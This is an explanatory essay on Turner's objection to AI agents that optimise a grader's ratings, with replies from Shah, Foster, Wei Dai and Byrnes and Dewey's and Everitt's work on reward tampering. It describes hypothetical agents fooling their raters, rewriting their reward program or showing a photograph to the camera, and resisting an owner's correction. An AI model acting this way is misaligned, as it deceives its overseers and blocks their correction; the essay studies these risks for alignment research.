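A better grader makes such plans rarer, but the actor still has a motive to find them. In one of Turner's examples, a group of people with AI assistance thinks for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce. He expects that some possible plan, a long sequence of actions, would impair their thinking and make them write down a huge number. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He did not base these estimates on experiments.

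Choosing a simpler goal doesn't seem to help. Even if the goal is just to pick five flowers, a superintelligent actor could find a plan that makes a grader wrongly believe it had picked them. Turner concludes that the difficulty comes from having the actor seek the grader's approval and has little to do with how complicated human values are. He also considers this arrangement wasteful, since the actor works to fool the grader while the grader works to avoid being fooled. He borrows a comparison with a toaster that has a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

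The argument concerns only what the finished system aims at, so developers can still use ratings in training. It doesn't require the actor to interfere with anything physical, since the rating could be hypothetical, such as the one Albert Einstein would give the plan if he thought about it for a while. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader-optimizer, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

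### An agent that values the outcome

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. The claim that it is unnecessary depends on his alternative, which he explains using the example of two imaginary children.

Suppose a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. At first, the two boys act alike. Then the first boy's model of his mother begins to reflect her crush on his gym teacher. Plans that keep him near the teacher now score slightly higher, so he spends more time there and less on his work. When he becomes far more intelligent, he finds that scribbling strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at a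 certain angle makes his model of her give a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for such things, because they have nothing to do with working hard.

Turner describes how the second boy might think. He meets his friends before school, and they start talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him distracted in his maths class. He wants to learn, so he looks for an excuse to leave and asks a classmate about a homework problem. He would probably rate this plan highly, but he wasn't looking for a plan that he would rate highly.

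Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet when he sees one or thinking of the shop when he is hungry. Removing one habit doesn't stop him from liking sweets. A planner that maximises a score needs that score to be right for every plan it might consider, whereas Turner thinks a value can be somewhat imprecise and still lead to good decisions.

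He adds that an intelligent agent can think about its own thinking. If it values diamonds, it can foresee that dwelling on a plan designed to deceive it would lead to fewer diamonds, and think about something else. The agent can still make mistakes. One reader imagined the second boy learning that brain surgery might improve his concentration, asking a friend to operate, and dying. Turner agreed this could happen, but said the boy would be trying to avoid such errors, while a grader-optimizer would be looking for them.

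In the bedroom example, a robot that aims at the owner's rating carries out plan B, which hides the mess and scores 9. If the robot instead applied the owner's standards to the outcomes its world model predicts, it would reject plans B and D, whose faults it can foresee. It would still carry out plan C, because its world model doesn't predict that the crates will fall over. The change prevents harm from the display and judgement errors but does nothing to reduce harm from the forecast error.

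A planner that aims at the goal itself instead of the rating may also choose bad plans because of errors in its own forecasts. Turner's sketch of a diamond-making agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts the first one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The planner that Tian and colleagues tested worked in a similar way and had no rater, yet more search often made its plans worse. Turner's agent would have to notice when this was happening, but his essays don't explain how it would recognise a forecast that looks right but is wrong.

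### Whether instilling values is easier than building a grader

Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, gave the most sustained reply. He agreed that a planner searching for high scores may find errors in the scoring, and called this an important argument. But he objected that Turner compared a planner with a flawed grader to one with correct values.

Shah argued that any useful AI has to select strongly among plans, and that information about what is good has to come from people. In Turner's story, for example, the second boy gets his values from the mother. She might get them slightly wrong and produce a boy who values challenges that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Shah therefore wanted to compare the risk that the agent tricks its evaluator with the risk that it acquires values other than the intended ones.

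Turner replied that the two cases differ even when everything goes to plan. An actor that wants high grades may not make diamonds even if its grader truly cares about them, whereas an AI that values diamonds will. He also repeated that values can be imperfect without causing disaster. Shah thought this missed the usual way values go wrong. Someone might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward an AI for showing it, and so teach the AI to value pictures of diamonds. Or the AI might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and fill the universe with quartz. Losing one habit from a good set may be harmless, but an agent with the wrong value uses all its intelligence to pursue the wrong thing.

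Charles Foster, who had commented on drafts of the essays, defended Turner's position. He separated how an agent should make decisions from how to train it to make them that way. To train a grader-optimizer, developers have to instil the wish for high grades and also build a grader that the agent can't exploit. To train an agent that values diamonds, they only have to instil that value, so one fewer thing can go wrong.

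Shah accepted this count but not the conclusion. He thought both difficulties arise because people struggle to judge an AI's plans accurately. Developers who misjudge plans during training reward the wrong ones and instil the wrong values, while developers who can judge plans accurately already have a good grader. He admitted this argument was loose. Perhaps judging plans fairly well is enough to instil a value, while a grader that has to withstand a search must be almost perfect.

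Suppose the owner misjudges one room in 100. If her mistakes are random, a robot can still learn from her ratings what a tidy room is. But a robot that compares 1,000 plans by rating will almost certainly find one that she misjudges, and the plans she overrates may get the highest ratings. So random errors favour Turner's approach. If her mistakes all have the same cause, such as never looking under the bed, training can teach the robot that clothes belong there, and Shah's objection applies in full. Earlier experiments with human raters suggest that shared, systematic errors are common.

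Turner summarised how difficult he thought each step was, along with his guess at Shah's view:

| Step | Kind of agent | Turner | Shah, as Turner understood him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended aim | Aims at high grades | Very, very hard | Hard |
| | Values the outcome | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from that aim | Aims at high grades | Extremely hard | Very hard |
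| | Values the outcome | Hard | Hard |

Shah also saw an advantage in using a grader. People often don't know exactly what they want, and values instilled in an AI may be hard to change later. A grader can leave open whether diamonds or sapphires are better and give its highest score to a plan that helps people find out. Foster answered that an AI that only wants high grades needs constant restraint, because it doesn't want the restraint to work. He thought that if people could read an AI's reasons well enough to restrain it, they should use that ability to shape what it wants.

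By the end, their views were closer. Foster said his side wasn't obviously right but seemed more promising on balance. Shah thought some third design would probably suit tasks such as helping people work out what they want, but if he had to choose between the two designs for those tasks, he would choose the grader-optimizer.

### Where a few plans come from

Turner pointed out that people usually consider only two or three plans, so they rarely come across one they badly overrate. Shah replied that a short list doesn't protect them by itself, because its safety depends on how the plans were chosen.

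If the robot draws three plans at random and one plan in 10,000 fools the owner, the chance that at least one of the three fools her is 0.03%. If the robot has instead learned to propose plans that get high ratings, and 30% of its proposals fool her, the chance is 66%, because the robot did most of its searching while it was learning, before it proposed the three plans.

Shah considered four ways to make a short list of plans safer. The AI could propose only plans similar to ones people have already tried, but eventually people will want new ones. It could draw from a safe subset of plans, but someone would have to define that subset. It could let its values guide which plans it thinks of, but that leaves the problem of instilling those values. Or it could select weakly, but then it probably wouldn't be very capable.

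Turner answered that the parts of an agent that generate and evaluate plans develop together. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans because they have spent years learning about different things. Similarly, an agent trained to get high outputs from a diamond grader would think of studying the grader, while an agent trained to find diamonds would think about diamonds. Turner would be surprised if the second agent came up with a plan to attack its own judgement. Shah agreed that training history matters, but pointed out that Turner's case for his design had mostly left it out.

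### Whether planning can do without evaluation

Another commenter thought Turner was refusing to deal with an unavoidable problem. The commenter argued that if searching for high-scoring plans is an effective way to get things done, people will build systems that do it, or systems will learn to do it internally, so researchers have to find out how to make it safe. Turner replied that he had nothing against planning, but objected to making an agent aim for a high output from a diamond grader when it could aim to make diamonds.

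The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the concern that an AI that doesn't search for the best-scoring plan might lose to a competitor that does, given equal resources. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every possible plan must also consider those most likely to corrupt its judgement, and spend effort protecting itself against them. On this view, a sensible agent would leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored.

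Wei Dai then pointed out that people already think in this selective way and still fall into cults and destructive ideologies, sometimes ones they invented themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner said this had raised his estimate of how common such ideas are, but noted that many spread because other people optimise them to persuade.

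Wei Dai also offered a case where grading seems to work. Funders in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money, receive many proposals, including some that may be designed to mislead them. The funders respond by improving their evaluations rather than concluding that giving grants is hopeless. Turner agreed that they should do this, since they live in a world with people who want their money. But he would not deliberately design a system full of applicants whose only aim was to impress the funders, especially if the applicants might become clever enough to predict every decision.

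### Simple graders and graders that learn

Byrnes thought Turner was really criticizing simple graders that are never updated and that judge a plan only by its predicted results. A person evaluating a plan can also notice that it seems suspicious, and a grader that learns could do the same. In the bedroom example, a fixed grader gives plan B's picture a 9 every time, while one that learns could lower its rating of spotless floors after the owner finds the clothes. Learning helps only with tricks that someone discovers, and it may come too late if the first successful trick does permanent harm.

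He also thought that moving the value into the agent can hide the conflict without ending it. A programmer who wants diamonds may get an AI that values diamonds but has a different concept of them. The AI may then find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds, while the programmer sees it as exploiting a gap in the definition.

In a later comment, Byrnes separated two claims. The first is that an agent chooses plans by the output of some evaluating process in its head. He considered this close to a tautology for people, who do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the agent's goal is a high output from that process. This is true of a hedonist who thinks about how to make his own thoughts feel good, but not of most people. The first claim can be true of an agent without the second, though Byrnes saw reasons why powerful learning systems might drift toward the second.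 Turner found nothing to disagree with here. He had already added a note to his essay saying that grader-optimization means the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor pursues, and that merely having a grader doesn't count.

### Current and future evaluation

An older distinction, which Daniel Dewey made in 2011, covers part of the same ground. Let P(T | p) be the probability that plan p leads to the course of events T. Write U_now for the evaluation function that the agent has at the time of planning, and U_T for the one that will be in place after T. Two agents can then choose plans as follows:

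$$\text{future evaluation: }\max_p\sum_T P(T\mid p)\,U_T(T),\qquad \text{current evaluation: }\max_p\sum_T P(T\mid p)\,U_{\text{now}}(T).$$

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that plans to maximise the reward it will receive belongs to the first kind. Dewey's alternative, the *observation-utility maximizer*, belongs to the second. Tom Everitt and co-authors developed the distinction further in a 2021 analysis of *reward tampering*, the problem that decoupled approval addresses.

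Suppose a program in the robot gives a tidy room 7 and the current, messy room 2. Plan F leaves the mess and rewrites the program to give every room 10. An agent that goes by future evaluation compares 10 with 7 and rewrites the program. An agent that goes by current evaluation uses the program as it stands, which gives plan F only 2, so it tidies.

Current evaluation doesn't correct a bad program. If the program rates the room by how much floor is visible, it gives plan B a 9 before and after, and both agents hide the mess. Everitt and co-authors also point out that an agent can leave the program alone and tamper with its inputs, for instance by putting a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera. One remedy is to evaluate what the agent believes about the room instead of the camera image. The robot knows it is looking at a photograph, so the photograph doesn't raise the rating.

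The drawback is the lock-in that Christiano wanted to avoid, since such a robot may have an incentive to stop the owner from correcting its program. Everitt and co-authors consider a variant that plans as if its function will never change, and so has no reason to protect it.

Turner's first boy already uses current evaluation. He searches for a plan that his mental model of his mother overrates, without trying to change her or the model. Turner's objection therefore still applies when tampering is ruled out, as he notes.

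Dewey's framework offers some help with errors, because the agent can be unsure which evaluation function is right. It then weights each candidate function by its probability given the evidence. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the owner cares only about the visible floor, which would make plan B worth 9, or about the whole room, which would make it worth 3. Plan A is worth 7 either way. The robot chooses plan A unless it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that she cares only about the floor. This works if the true function is among the candidates and the robot learns about it from evidence that isn't misleading.

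### What the argument means for approval-directed agents

Turner applied his objection to approval-directed agents, to approval-based amplification if the trained agent ultimately aims for the overseer's approval, and to some forms of indirect normativity. An approval-directed agent doesn't need to tamper with its rater, but the rater's errors can still determine which action it takes.

Turner allowed that the danger depends on what counts as an action. An agent choosing among a few movements has little room to exploit anyone, but one that can write a three-paragraph message has a vast number of options. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible strings of 200 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but Turner expected a smart agent to find some that would seriously mislead a reader. Christiano's proposal to make the agent approval-directed on the inside is meant to prevent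 that search, and it resembles Turner's solution more than the essays suggest. Both steer what the agent thinks about instead of only scoring the result, Christiano's through the rater's disapproval of the search and Turner's through the agent's own values.

Turner distinguished two AIs that use indirect normativity. The first searches for the plan an idealised civilisation would rate highest. The second works out which program such a civilisation would recommend, runs it and shuts itself off. He objected only to the first. Wei Dai replied that the civilisation could compare the text of each plan with "run the recommended program, then shut down" and give a 1 to a match and a 0 to everything else, which would make the first AI as safe as the second. Turner thought this was a good point if a text comparison is enough. But he thought the risk would return if the civilisation had to understand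 the plan to be sure that it wasn't something else in disguise, so he still tentatively preferred the second AI.

Shah doubted that the line between the two kinds of agent was clear. Turner's sketch of a diamond-making agent also had a part that proposed changes and a part that scored them, so Shah asked why it wasn't a grader-optimizer. Turner answered that it would become one if the scoring part counted the predicted output of a diamond grader instead of the predicted diamonds, and if the proposing part had learned its habits from that grader. Shah thought that both kinds of agent need something that notices when a plan is a trick, and that it can be better or worse at this. He never found a definition that excluded Turner's sketch and included approval-directed agents.

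The dispute affects the choice of what to aim for more than the choice of training methods. Shah thought that most AI systems in the near to medium term would probably have direct goals even if developers trained them with amplification or debate. He would still want to use those methods to instill good goals. Turner agreed that such training would produce direct goals, and was glad that developers probably wouldn't get grader-optimizers even if they tried. Foster gave the example of a simulated robot trained on human ratings to do a backflip. He thought it had learned to do the backflip, not to predict what the raters would say.

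MONA (2025) used people's approval only in training, which Turner's argument allows. In 2026, Byrnes described a person who takes pride in being honest and cares about approval but doesn't want to get it by deceit. Such a person doesn't fit neatly on either side of Turner's distinction. When Turner later reread one of his essays, he still thought it contained a medium-sized insight about how agents think, which might eventually apply to agents built from language models.

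It is hard to tell which aim a trained system has. Foster mentioned agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to go right behave identically until someone moves the coin. Similarly, a robot that wants a tidy bedroom and one that wants a high rating may behave identically as long as the owner rates every room correctly. To tell them apart, she would need a plan that she knows would have fooled her, and see whether the robot chooses it when it thinks she doesn't know.
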